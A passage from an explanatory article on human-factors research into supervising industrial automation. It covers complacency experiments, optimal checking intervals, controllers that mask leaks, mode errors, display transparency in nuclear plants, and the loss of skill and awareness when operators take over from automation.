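Bahner and colleagues directly measured how people checked an automated aid. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system whose five subsystems kept the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within limits. When a fault occurred, the aid normally raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the past four minutes. They had to click to see each item, which disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer could record exactly what each student checked. The students also had to note a reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared at random.

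All the students were warned that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of the ten faults for about half of them and worked perfectly for the rest. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the miss in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training.

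When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the difference almost disappeared, and 22% of the warned group and 18% of the experienced group failed to notice. The warned students had apparently learned from one failure what they hadn't learned from the warning. But the groups were tiny, and the 18% was two people out of 11.

The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Experiencing missed alarms in training made no difference to this error. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper gave students wrong diagnoses in training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check more when the aid gave no alarm. People evidently learn to distrust only the function that has failed, which matters for training that uses deliberate failures.

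About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to refute the diagnosis. They still accepted the advice, so more frequent checking would not have helped them.

### How often it pays to check

Operators can reasonably check somewhat less often when automation is reliable. Suppose a level gauge fails silently once every five years on average, or once in 43,800 hours. The expected number of failures in a 12-hour shift is 12 ÷ 43,800, or about 0.0003. If four crews share the work, each operator will be on duty for such a failure about once in 20 years.

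Suppose also that a check takes one minute and costs $1 of the operator's time, and that an unnoticed failure wastes $10,000 of product an hour. If operators check every *T* hours, a failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average, so the expected cost is:

cost per hour = 1/*T* + (10,000 ÷ 43,800) × *T*/2

The first term is the cost of checking, which falls as the interval grows, and the second is the expected waste, which rises. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2 × 43,800 ÷ 10,000), or about three hours. The next table shows the same calculation for a less reliable gauge and a more reliable one.

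| Average time between failures | Best interval between checks | Checks per 12-hour shift | Checks for each failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 56 minutes | 13 | 4,700 |
| 5 years | 3 hours | 4 | 14,800 |
| 50 years | 9.4 hours | 1.3 | 46,800 |

If a gauge fails a tenth as often, operators should check it about a third as often, because the best checking rate is proportional to the square root of the failure rate. An operator who checks it only a tenth as often is checking too rarely, but will probably never find out. At the best rate for the five-year gauge, the crews make nearly 15,000 checks for each failure they find, so almost every check will seem to have been a waste of time.

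Operators may also be unable to check equipment at the best rate. An operator with 200 loops, the industry's rule of thumb, would need 800 minutes to check each one four times, but the shift is only 720 minutes long. Operators have to skip some checks, and it makes sense to skip those on the most reliable equipment first.

Manual checks work even less well for fast faults. If a tank overflows seven minutes after its gauge sticks, a check every three hours has only about a 4% chance of catching the fault in time. To be sure of catching it, the operator would have to check every seven minutes, at a cost of about $375,000 for each failure caught. That may be cheap compared with a large explosion, but checking seven such gauges would take up the operator's whole shift. An independent trip catches the fault without using any of the operator's time.

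### When a missed failure counts as complacency

Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Anyone watching many instruments will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one fails. Even the ideal operator of the five-year gauge takes an hour and a half on average to notice a failure. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator looked less often than an ideal observer would. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes their related complaint that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

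The 1993 experiment does not meet this standard, because Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from the failures people missed. Later researchers recorded eye movements. According to Merritt and colleagues, people who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated display. This is better evidence, but it does not show that they looked less than they should have.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing benchmark in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modeled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applied the model to existing data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model's optimum, but they became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made them less efficient, so Bagheri and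 Jamieson doubted that complacency explained the poor detection.

In their model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, but in the gauge example, the best rate of checking falls as reliability rises. Whether an operator counts as complacent therefore depends on the costs and risks that the researcher assigns to the ideal observer. In a real plant, perhaps nobody knows those values well enough to say whether an operator's checking was reasonable.

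Direct measurements also cast doubt on whether people adjust their checking to reliability at all. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They spread their gaze fairly evenly across the displays, and reliability hardly affected how well they detected failures. Under the square-root rule, they should have looked at the least reliable display about 2.4 times as often as the most reliable one, because it failed six times as often. Participants detected fewer failures when their workload was high. They also overlooked the automation's missed problems about two and a half times as often as its false alarms.

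Those participants saw good and bad automation side by side, while people in the 1993 experiment had a single automated system. This may explain part of the difference, since frequent failures on one display might have kept participants alert to all the displays.

The students' responses to the wrong diagnosis come closest to meeting Moray and Inagaki's test. Bahner and colleagues listed the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, then calculated the share each student had looked at. Students checked an average of 60% over the first nine faults. Those who later accepted the wrong diagnosis had habitually checked less, averaging 49%, compared with 89% for those who rejected it.

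Even this benchmark is incomplete, because it defines what a full check requires but not whether one was worth the time. By the last fault, the aid had given 11 correct diagnoses in a row during the test, and the students had other tasks to do. A student who checked only half the readings may have taken a reasonable risk, even though the aid's last diagnosis was wrong.

The evidence is weaker for missed alarms, where the automation fails to report a fault. Before faults, students who had experienced missed alarms in training requested information about 19 times a minute and the others about 14 times, but Bahner and colleagues had no ideal rate to compare with these figures. Students who noticed the first missed alarm had not checked measurably more than those who overlooked it, though the groups were so small that chance could hide a real difference. Still, if an investigator had concluded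 that a particular student was careless because they overlooked the missed alarm, that student's record of checking would not have supported the conclusion.

### Wandering minds and eye movements

Operators can also keep their eyes on a screen while thinking about something else. In a review, Gouraud and colleagues report estimates that people's minds wander 24% to 60% of the time, and more often during long, easy or monotonous tasks. In a flight simulator, Casner and Schooler found that pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. The pilots could have used the free time to plan ahead but tended to think about unrelated matters.

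Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency might free attention, which then drifts to other thoughts. They accept that drifting attention could also lead to complacency. A year later, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested part of this idea in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*. They asked 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA to supervise an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong side in five of 67 encounters on one day and in 27 on another. About every two minutes, participants answered questions on a second screen about what they had been thinking about and how much they trusted the system.

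Participants trusted the better autopilot more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 on average against 2.9 for the other, but how often their minds wandered did not differ significantly between the two. Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Mind wandering therefore resembled the vigilance decrement more than complacency. Before participants reported unrelated thoughts, their pupils were smaller and they blinked more often.

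Participants still caught most errors, on average 4.6 of the five and 23.4 of the 27, although the paper lists these figures under the wrong autopilots. An orange circle marked each impending collision, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures that give no warning.

In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a long session from that of a long wait between events. For about 90 minutes, 12 volunteers watched four values on a simplified aircraft display and judged whether the autopilot's changes followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. The researchers expected participants to disengage during long waits and to lose vigilance over the session.

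After longer waits, participants responded more slowly. Their eyes had made fewer jumps around the display and rested longer on each point. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, which suggested fatigue, but their responses did not become measurably slower or less accurate, perhaps partly because of a break halfway through. Operators might respond well even when they look tired, or disengage while still looking alert.

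The effects were small. Responses were an estimated quarter of a second or so slower after the longest wait than after the shortest, which hardly matters when an operator has minutes to respond. Ficarella and colleagues left out the changes that drew no response, about 10% of the total, so their results do not show whether long waits made people miss more events. A computer using only eye movements could tell slow responses from fast ones at best 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A control room could not rely on such a system to detect operators who had stopped paying attention.

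### How far students resemble plant operators

The students in the life-support experiment were new to the simulation and had one four-hour practice session before the day of the test. Their aid mishandled three faults in 100 minutes, while a plant operator may work for years without seeing a particular controller fail. Students in such experiments therefore have stronger reasons to check than operators do, so the results could understate how far checking declines in a plant. Gouraud and colleagues make a similar point about their own volunteers, who were novices, whereas real operators supervise their systems for thousands of hours.

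Other differences favour the operators. They know how their plant normally behaves, so they may notice an odd reading without deliberately checking for it. Their screens also keep readings in view, while the students had to request each one. Operators talk to colleagues in the field and face real consequences if they miss a fault. These experiments do not show whether such advantages outweigh the effect of rarer failures, so a figure such as 80% should not be applied to a control room. The experiments also do not cover what happens when a higher degree of automation fails. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* links such failures to worse takeovers.

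Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Much of the evidence about professionals comes from aviation. Mosier and others, cited by Gouraud and colleagues, analysed American aviation incident reports and found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of the incidents where they suspected over-reliance on automation. The figure covers only those suspected incidents, so it does not measure how often professionals fail to check automation.

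Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a second operator in the control room may accept the same wrong diagnosis as the first.

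## How automatic control hides faults and surprises its supervisors

An operator who checks every reading can still miss a fault if the control system is compensating for it. A level controller opens its valve the same way whether the plant is using more water or a pipe has started to leak. Bainbridge calls this camouflage because the control system counteracts the changes a failure causes, which hides any trend until it is too late to control it.

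### A leak behind a steady level

Suppose a 10-cubic-metre tank, normally half full, supplies cooling water to a plant. The plant uses 40 cubic metres an hour, and a level controller replaces the water through a valve that can pass 100 cubic metres an hour, so the valve is normally 40% open. The tank then starts to leak, and every minute the leak grows by one cubic metre an hour. The controller opens the valve by another percentage point each minute, so the level stays very close to 50%.

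After an hour, the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate for the leak. The leak continues to grow, and *t* minutes later the tank has lost *t*²/120 cubic metres. A low-level alarm sounds when the level falls to 40%. At a level of 10%, the pumps draw in air and the plant loses its cooling.

| Minutes since the leak began | Leak (m³ an hour) | Valve opening | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
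| 0 | 0 | 40% | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 30 | 70% | 50% |
| 60 | 60 | 100% | 50% |
| 71 | 71 | 100% | 40%, alarm sounds |
| 82 | 82 | 100% | 10%, cooling fails |

The operator has 11 minutes between the alarm and the loss of cooling. If the valve had stayed at 40%, the alarm would have sounded 11 minutes after the leak began, and the operator would again have had 11 minutes. In this example, the controller leaves the operator the same time after the alarm but makes that time much less useful. With a fixed valve, the leak is still small when the alarm sounds, and the operator can hold the level for most of an hour by opening the valve further. When the controller is running, the leak is more than six times as large by then and the valve is already fully open, so the operator has to isolate the leak or shut down the plant within 11 minutes.

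An alarm set to sound when the valve was 50% open would recover the lost time, giving the operator 72 minutes before the cooling failed. Bainbridge recommends this kind of check, writing that the automatic system should also monitor unusual movement of variables.

The valve also opens when the plant uses more water, so this alarm would sometimes sound when nothing was wrong. A better alarm would compare the flow into the tank with the flow to the plant. While the level is steady, any difference between the two must be water leaking out. If each flow meter is accurate to within one cubic metre an hour, meter error alone cannot produce a difference of more than two cubic metres an hour. This leak would trigger an alarm set at that threshold within about four minutes.

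Fouling in a heat exchanger can stay hidden for months. Suppose that deposits build up in a cooler that condenses vapour, and the controller adds cooling water to make up for the poorer heat transfer. Let *U* be the exchanger's capacity to transfer heat and *C* the water flow, in units that make both equal to 1 when the exchanger is clean. In a simple model, the heat removed is proportional to:

*C* × (1 − e^(−*U*/*C*))

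If *U* falls by one percentage point a week, the controller needs 20% more water after ten weeks and 63% more after 20 weeks. If the valve can at most double the flow, it is fully open in week 24. An operator who extrapolated from the first ten weeks would not expect that until week 50. An alarm at 20% extra flow would give 14 weeks' notice, enough to plan a cleaning.

In *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems in Control Room Settings*, Andersson (2010) calls such failures brittle. Under manual control, performance often declines gradually, so people notice, but under automatic control it may stay normal and then collapse. Bainbridge concludes that automatic systems should fail obviously. Taken literally, this would remove much of the benefit of automatic control, because controllers are there to absorb disturbances. The plant can keep that benefit if the control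 system also shows operators how much it is compensating.

### What is it doing, why, and what will it do next?

Operators can also be surprised by automation that is working as designed. In 1997, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described such automation surprises, drawing largely on airline cockpits, where pilots asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Andersson explains that modern automation can change modes in response to sensors or connected systems, without a command from the supervisor. Sarter and Woods later studied Airbus A320 pilots and linked some of their surprises to a highly autonomous flight computer that showed little of what it was doing.

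Andersson found the same three questions in Swedish nuclear power stations. He observed turbine operators in a full-scale simulator, then interviewed seven of them about the automatic system that starts and stops the turbine. The system takes the turbine through eight stable states, from standstill to supplying the grid. At each step, it checks that certain conditions are met before continuing.

One operator complained that the automatic turbine system "doesn't show what it is doing." Its panel stays dark when all conditions are met and describes the equipment involved only in text, so operators have to look at other panels to see which pumps and valves are moving. If a condition lapses for a moment, a light blinks, but the system does not record the lapse in the control room's event list, so operators can't find the reason there. Operators also find it hard to see how long a condition has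 been met, which matters because an unmet condition can send the turbine back to a lower state.

Operators can run the turbine by hand, let the system carry out one sequence at a time, or let it run through all the sequences. They often chose to run one sequence at a time because this gave them the system's speed and accuracy as well as time to check each result. In fully automatic operation, the sequences could move faster than operators could follow, and faults were harder to trace. The seven interviews show how a panel can leave operators unable to answer each of the three questions, but they are too few to establish how often operators are surprised.

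### The right action in the wrong mode

Most control loops have several modes, which determine what an operator's entry does. These are the usual ones, though names vary between manufacturers.

| Mode | What the operator sets | What determines the valve position |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The valve opening | The operator's entry |
| Automatic | The set value for this loop | The loop's controller |
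| Cascade | The set value for another loop | A second controller, which adjusts this loop's set value |
| Optimiser in charge | Upper and lower limits | An optimiser, which adjusts the set values of many loops |

In cascade, the cooling-water tank would have two controllers. The level controller would calculate how much water the tank needs and pass that figure to a flow controller, which would move the valve. Suppose the operator wants a reserve of water before maintenance and raises the level's set value from 50% to 60%. This is the correct action in cascade, but if a colleague put the flow controller in manual that morning to test the valve, the new set value has no effect. The operator may wait some time for the level to rise, and meanwhile the controllers will not compensate for a leak either.

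The opposite mistake is to assume that a loop is in manual when an optimiser is controlling it. The operator changes the flow, the optimiser changes it back, and the operator may conclude that the valve is faulty. In both cases, the operator understands the process but is wrong about what is controlling the loop, so more knowledge of chemistry or heat transfer would not prevent the error.

Andersson describes a similar error by a turbine operator during a test programme. In other control room systems, leaving an alarm unaccepted does not affect the plant, but on the automatic turbine system the operator had to press a separate button to see which conditions were unfulfilled. He started a sequence without pressing it, so he did not know that one condition was unfulfilled, and the turbine tripped. Operators seldom used the system, which made it harder to remember that it worked differently.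 Andersson reports that similar events had happened in simulator training.

### Disturbances from other units

A disturbance can also reach operators from equipment they neither control nor see. Suppose four process units share a steam main fed by three boilers that can each produce 100 tonnes an hour. Each unit uses 60 tonnes an hour to keep its process hot, and its steam valve is 60% open. One boiler trips, leaving 200 tonnes an hour to meet a demand of 240.

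The pressure in the main begins to fall. Each unit's temperature controller opens the steam valve further to keep the flow at 60 tonnes an hour, so total demand stays at 240 and the pressure keeps falling. If flow is proportional to valve opening and steam pressure, the temperatures stay normal until the pressure has fallen by 40%. All the valves are then fully open, and all four units start to lose heat at once. The pressure settles at half its normal value, with 50 tonnes an hour going to each unit.

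If the valves had stayed at 60%, each unit would also have received 50 tonnes an hour, but the pressure would have settled at 83% of normal. The four controllers therefore bring in no extra steam in the end. They delay the loss of temperature but leave the site with much lower steam pressure, which could stop pumps driven by steam turbines. Each operator would see a heating problem in one unit, although the cause was in the boiler house. A site can avoid the collapse by automatically cutting off steam to less important users when a boiler trips.

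Electrical networks also link units, so a brief drop in voltage can stop motors in several of them at once. A failed data link can be harder to notice. If the screen keeps showing the last value received, the operator sees a steady reading, and a controller using the same value stops responding to the real process. Control systems can mark such values as out of date, but the warning helps only if operators see it and the controller responds safely to missing data.

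Shared services also weaken the case for letting one person supervise several units from a remote centre. Suppose an operator covers six units, and each needs 20 minutes of close attention twice in a 12-hour shift. If the disturbances are independent, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of the other five units already needs attention when a new disturbance begins. A company might accept that risk. But if the units share steam, a boiler trip disturbs all six at once, and the average workload is a poor guide to whether one person can cope. The operator may also have to remember which mode each loop is in at every unit, without a colleague nearby who has just walked past the equipment.

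Optimisers connect many loops within a unit. A common type is the model predictive controller, which Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues studied in *The MPC Elucidator* (2002; reprinted in Johnsen, *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, 2011). A medium-sized one keeps 20 to 30 measured variables within limits by adjusting six to eight others, usually valves or the set values of simpler controllers. It uses a model of the process to predict the effect of each change and moves the plant towards higher production or lower energy costs. Operators set the limits, within a range that an engineer has fixed.

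Guerlain and colleagues spent 45 hours at industrial sites, interviewing seven control engineers and observing and interviewing ten operators. They found that the controller's behaviour could be very confusing when it ran out of freedom. Its remaining freedom is the number of adjustable variables not at a limit, minus the number of measured variables that are at a limit or that the operator has fixed. If six adjustable variables can still move and five measured variables are at their limits, the remaining freedom is one. If two more measured variables reach their limits, it falls to minus one and the controller shuts itself off.

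Before that happens, the controller may cut production sharply to keep every variable within its limits. The operator sees a unit that seemed healthy suddenly slow down. Often the operator only needs to widen the limits on one variable, but first has to find which one. On the displays then in use, an operator had to open at least 40 screens to find out what a controller with 36 variables was optimising.

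The cause may also date from several weeks earlier. Guerlain and colleagues found that operators tended to tighten the limits over time to suit local conditions. Each change might be harmless at the time, but together they left the controller less room to respond when conditions shifted. The displays did not record earlier limits or the reasons for changing them, so an operator could inherit a problem from previous shifts.

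The controller already calculated a figure for how much it was adjusting the process, but operators could not see it. Guerlain and colleagues added a graph of this figure to a prototype display. An unexpected rise would show operators that the controller was making larger adjustments than usual, even if every measured value was still normal.

### Showing operators what the automation is doing

The usual remedy for hidden automation is to make it transparent, but "transparent" has two opposite meanings. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish seeing into automation from seeing through it. Operators see into automation when displays show its goals, activities and limits, and see through it when it works so smoothly that they seem to deal directly with the process. A controller that perfectly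 hides a leak is transparent in the second sense, so a company that asks for transparent automation should specify which kind it wants.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested the first kind in three experiments with licensed operating crews on full-scale simulators of nuclear power stations. The first two experiments dealt with automation of individual components, including controllers, interlocks, functions that keep values within operating or safety limits, and programs that switch groups of equipment on or off in a fixed order. In the third, automation carried out the operating procedures.

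*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, describes the displays and measures. For component automation, the screens showed automatic activity next to the relevant equipment, and extra displays gave details of controllers and programs. Crews also heard spoken messages about what the automation was doing. In the third experiment, crews supervised an automated cold start of the reactor and had to intervene if it was interrupted. Some crews had only the ordinary process readings, while others also had two displays showing the automation's past and current steps, planned actions and alerts.

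| Measure | Component automation, experiments 1 and 2 | Procedure automation, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to disturbances | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of process deviations | Better | Worse |
| Achievement of operating goals | Better | No difference |
| Perceived workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in the first, better in the second | No difference |

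The improvement in situation awareness depended on what the crews were told. In the first experiment, the system reported what equipment had failed but not why, and the operators' ratings of their own awareness did not improve. In the second, ratings rose when spoken messages also explained the cause. Operators may therefore need to know why equipment failed as well as what failed, although people who have just heard an explanation may simply feel better informed. The third experiment measured awareness differently, by testing operators' knowledge of changes in the process, so its result on awareness is hard to compare with the other two.

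The third experiment's decline in detection is harder to dismiss, and crews with the new displays also checked system information less. Operators without the displays may have noticed wrong readings because they had to use the process readings to infer the automation's progress, while those with the displays could follow the automation without looking at the plant as closely. In the first two experiments, much of the new information appeared beside the equipment it described, so operators could watch both together.

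Greater trust may also have contributed. Jamieson's conference slides in Johnsen's collection describe what appears to be the same experiment. The automation worked towards 50% reactor power, pausing when it met a problem until the operator pressed a button. Operators liked the displays and trusted the automation more, but they detected problems less well. They also found the automation's strategy unclear when it paused, which was when they most needed to understand it.

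These explanations are tentative because the third experiment changed several things at once. The automation had a larger role, the information appeared on separate displays, and the operators had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) add, in slides apparently about the same study (*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*), that it also varied staffing across several reactors, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios. A fairer test would show the same information about procedure automation either on separate displays or beside the affected equipment, and compare how many deviations crews detected in each case.

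Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency appears to work for component automation but urge caution about extending it to automation that acts for the operator. Research from other fields does not settle the question. Only four of the 17 experiments in the review are known to have used people experienced in the task, and Skraaning and Jamieson's was the only nuclear study. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues studied people who used automated advice to control uninhabited vehicles. More transparency helped them use the advice accurately, but letting them choose how much information to see brought no further gain. That system proposed a plan and waited for an answer, which is quite different from automation that is already starting a reactor.

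### Measuring surprise before the outcome is known

Like complacency, "automation surprise" explains nothing if investigators infer it only from the bad outcome. After an accident, they can nearly always find something the operators did not expect, and in a modern plant, automation will usually have been involved. Operators who were just as mistaken when nothing went wrong seldom appear in the records, so investigators cannot tell from accident reports how often surprise leads to harm.

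Researchers could avoid this problem by pausing a simulator just before the automation acts and asking the operator what it will do next and how sure they are. They could then resume the simulation and compare the answer with what happens. Afterwards, they could ask the operator why the automation acted and check the explanation against the automation's log. This would separate events that operators did not expect from events that they could not explain.

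An operator who is 95% sure of each of 200 predictions should still be wrong about ten times. An operator who is wrong 30 times misunderstands the automation, and researchers can test whether a new display corrects the misunderstanding. The pauses would probably make operators think about the automation more than usual, so the method might underestimate how often it surprises them in ordinary work.

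Jamieson and Skraaning describe a comparable attempt to identify when operators were out of the loop. During the simulations, a process expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to lose or regain its grasp of events. Researchers combined these judgements with measures of awareness and task performance, simulator logs, video and interviews. They looked for unusually poor results, and experts then reviewed the possible cases. They found 17 cases in which operators had probably been out of the loop and 127 in which they had stayed in it.

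The live judgements are valuable because the expert made them before the outcome was clear. But researchers who search for unusually poor results may miss operators who misunderstood the automation but were lucky. After experts examined the 17 events in detail, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected performance losses under high automation had not occurred. This is consistent with the poorer detection among crews who had the new displays, since a display can make operators slightly less observant on average without causing any single lapse that an expert would notice.

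## Why taking over from automation goes wrong

An operator who discovers that an automatic controller has been masking a leak still has to take over from it. This is harder for someone who has only been watching the plant, because people who run it by hand know a good deal that the screens don't show.

### What the person in control knows

Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In her account, operators in control keep in their heads the results of predictions and decisions they have already made, including decisions about what to do next, rather than raw readings. These results take time to build up.

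Suppose a reactor is 3°C too warm at a change of shift. The outgoing operator reduced the feed eight minutes ago, knows that the temperature takes about 15 minutes to respond, and expects it to return to normal by itself. She also knows that a colleague outside is about to switch cooling-water pumps, which caused a brief drop in flow last time. Her replacement sees only the high temperature. If he opens the cooling valve, he corrects the same error twice, and the reactor will soon be too cold.

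Situation awareness is knowing the plant's present state, what that state means and where the plant is heading. The replacement knows the present state but not where the plant is heading, because he does not know about the earlier action that is still taking effect. A trend graph would help him a little, but it would not show the planned pump change or why his colleague reduced the feed.

An operator who takes over at a shift change can at least question the previous operator, but an automatic controller cannot explain its actions. Operators also usually take over from a controller at a bad moment, when they are out of the loop, meaning that watching instead of controlling has left them without the current knowledge or the skill to take over. The operator of the blocked xylene column has ten minutes from the alarm, less than the shortest time that Bainbridge's manual operators allowed themselves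 just to get ready.

The comparison is rough, because Bainbridge mentions the early arrivals in passing and did not measure how long an operator needs to understand a plant. Bainbridge also notes that when a failure develops within seconds and without warning, knowing the plant's recent history does not help even an operator in full control, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem in an experiment published in 1995, where an expert system took over varying amounts of a navigation task. As the system did more of the task, people's situation awareness fell, and they performed worse when it failed and they had to continue by hand. Intermediate levels of automation, which kept people involved in the decisions, seemed to preserve awareness and manual performance best. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between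 the levels, so a lighter workload does not easily explain the result.

### Losing the touch

Short experiments of this kind mainly reveal lost awareness, because they end before skills have time to fade. Operators in a real plant may go years without controlling a process by hand. Bainbridge argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how far to move a control and when, so a formerly experienced operator may become an inexperienced one. She cites several studies of operators moving a process from one steady value to another. Experienced operators made very few adjustments, and the process moved quickly and smoothly to its new value. With inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target.

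A simple model shows why operators need to judge the size and timing of their corrections well. Suppose the oil leaving a furnace is 10°C below its target. Opening the fuel valve by one percentage point raises the temperature by 2°C, but the change takes ten minutes to appear. A skilled operator opens the valve by five points and waits. An operator who has forgotten the delay checks after five minutes, sees no improvement and makes the same correction again. A third operator has also forgotten how much the valve changes the temperature, and makes every correction 20% too large.

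| Minutes | One correction, then waits | Full correction every 5 minutes | Corrections 20% too large every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10°C | −10°C | −10°C |
| 5 | −10°C | −10°C | −10°C |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | +2°C |
| 15 | 0 | +10°C | +14°C |
| 20 | 0 | +10°C | +12°C |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | −5°C |
| 30 | 0 | −10°C | −19°C |

The second operator keeps the oil temperature swinging indefinitely, and the third makes each swing larger than the last, even though nothing is wrong with the furnace in either case. An operator who knows they are out of practice can avoid the swings by correcting only a quarter of the error every five minutes, but the oil is then still 1°C too cold after half an hour. Such slow correction is little help if the operator has only ten minutes.

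In a real takeover, the plant is usually faulty too. If the fuel valve is partly stuck, even the skilled operator's correction will fall short, but the skilled operator can at least conclude that the valve is not behaving as usual. Bainbridge points out that an unpractised operator cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from a misjudged adjustment. Unpractised operators also have the extra work of undoing their own mistakes just when they need to find the fault.

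### Losing the knowledge to diagnose

To diagnose faults, operators need to know how the plant behaves, and this knowledge fades too. Bainbridge explains that people recall knowledge less easily the less they use it, and that they acquire this kind only by acting on the plant and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute, because trainees have nothing to connect the theory to and soon forget it. Written procedures are not enough either, because they never cover every fault. Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions fall short.

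More reliable automation gives operators less practice at taking over. Suppose a controller fails once a month and four crews share the shifts. Each crew then takes over about three times a year. If engineers make the controller ten times as reliable, each crew takes over about once every three years. Calling a supervisor may not help, because a supervisor who has not practised or reviewed the relevant knowledge cannot take over either.

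Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. An operator who was 25 when she wrote would be 68 now, so most plants have presumably reached that point. It is hard to say whether their operators diagnose faults less well than their predecessors did. The studies she cites compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they show how much skill helps but not how quickly people lose it. To measure that, researchers have to test the same people before and after a period without practice.

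Lost awareness and lost skill need different remedies. Better information may quickly bring an operator up to date on the state of the plant, but only practice, such as refresher training, can restore a skill.

### Stages, levels and the degree of automation

If taking over is hard because operators have been watching instead of acting, it should be easier in a less automated plant. To test this, researchers need a way to compare how automated two systems are. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) describes the two main approaches. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank ranked automation on a single ten-point scale by how much authority the computer has. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different level. A leak from a cooling-water tank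 illustrates the stages.

| Stage | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Displays every flow reading | Picks out the readings that do not balance |
| Interpreting it | Calculates how much water is missing | Diagnoses a leak and names the pipe |
| Choosing an action | Lists the valves that might isolate the leak | Selects one valve |
| Carrying it out | Closes the valve if the operator approves | Closes the valve without asking |

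The degree of automation increases when a machine does more within a stage or takes on a later stage as well. A system that diagnoses the leak and selects a valve is therefore more automated than one that only diagnoses the leak. The scale ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are, so nobody can say that one system is twice as automated as another. Some pairs cannot be ranked at all. For example, a system that diagnoses very well but gives no advice is neither clearly more nor clearly less automated than one that diagnoses crudely and makes a simple recommendation.

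Real plants are even harder to classify. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 1998 experiment at the Halden research project in Norway, for which two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six reactor scenarios as having high or low automation. The researchers later tried to confirm this classification from the simulator's records of how often and for how long controllers, interlocks and automatic programs had been active. They could get almost any classification, depending on how they counted.

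### What 18 experiments found

The most influential evidence on degree of automation (DOA) comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. Its conclusion, known as the lumberjack effect, is that more automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but leave people worse off when it fails. The name comes from a saying about trees, that the higher they are, the harder they fall. Several of the same researchers defend this conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020).

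The meta-analysis used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated, ranked their results, and compared every pair of versions. Tau is +1 if the more automated version always did better and −1 if it always did worse. Versions whose results did not differ significantly counted as ties. For example, if the most automated of three versions beats the other two and those two tie, tau is 0.82. The overall figure for each measure is the plain average across experiments.

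| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Rose with automation | Little or no change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation works | 16 | +0.509 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.337 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.242 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A tau of −0.337 measures how consistently performance fell as automation increased, not how far it fell, so it does not mean that people performed a third worse. A one-second delay counts as much as a ten-minute delay if both are statistically significant. An experiment with few participants also counts as much as one with many, and is more likely to produce ties because it can detect only large differences. Some of the zeros may therefore be real effects that the experiment was too small to detect.

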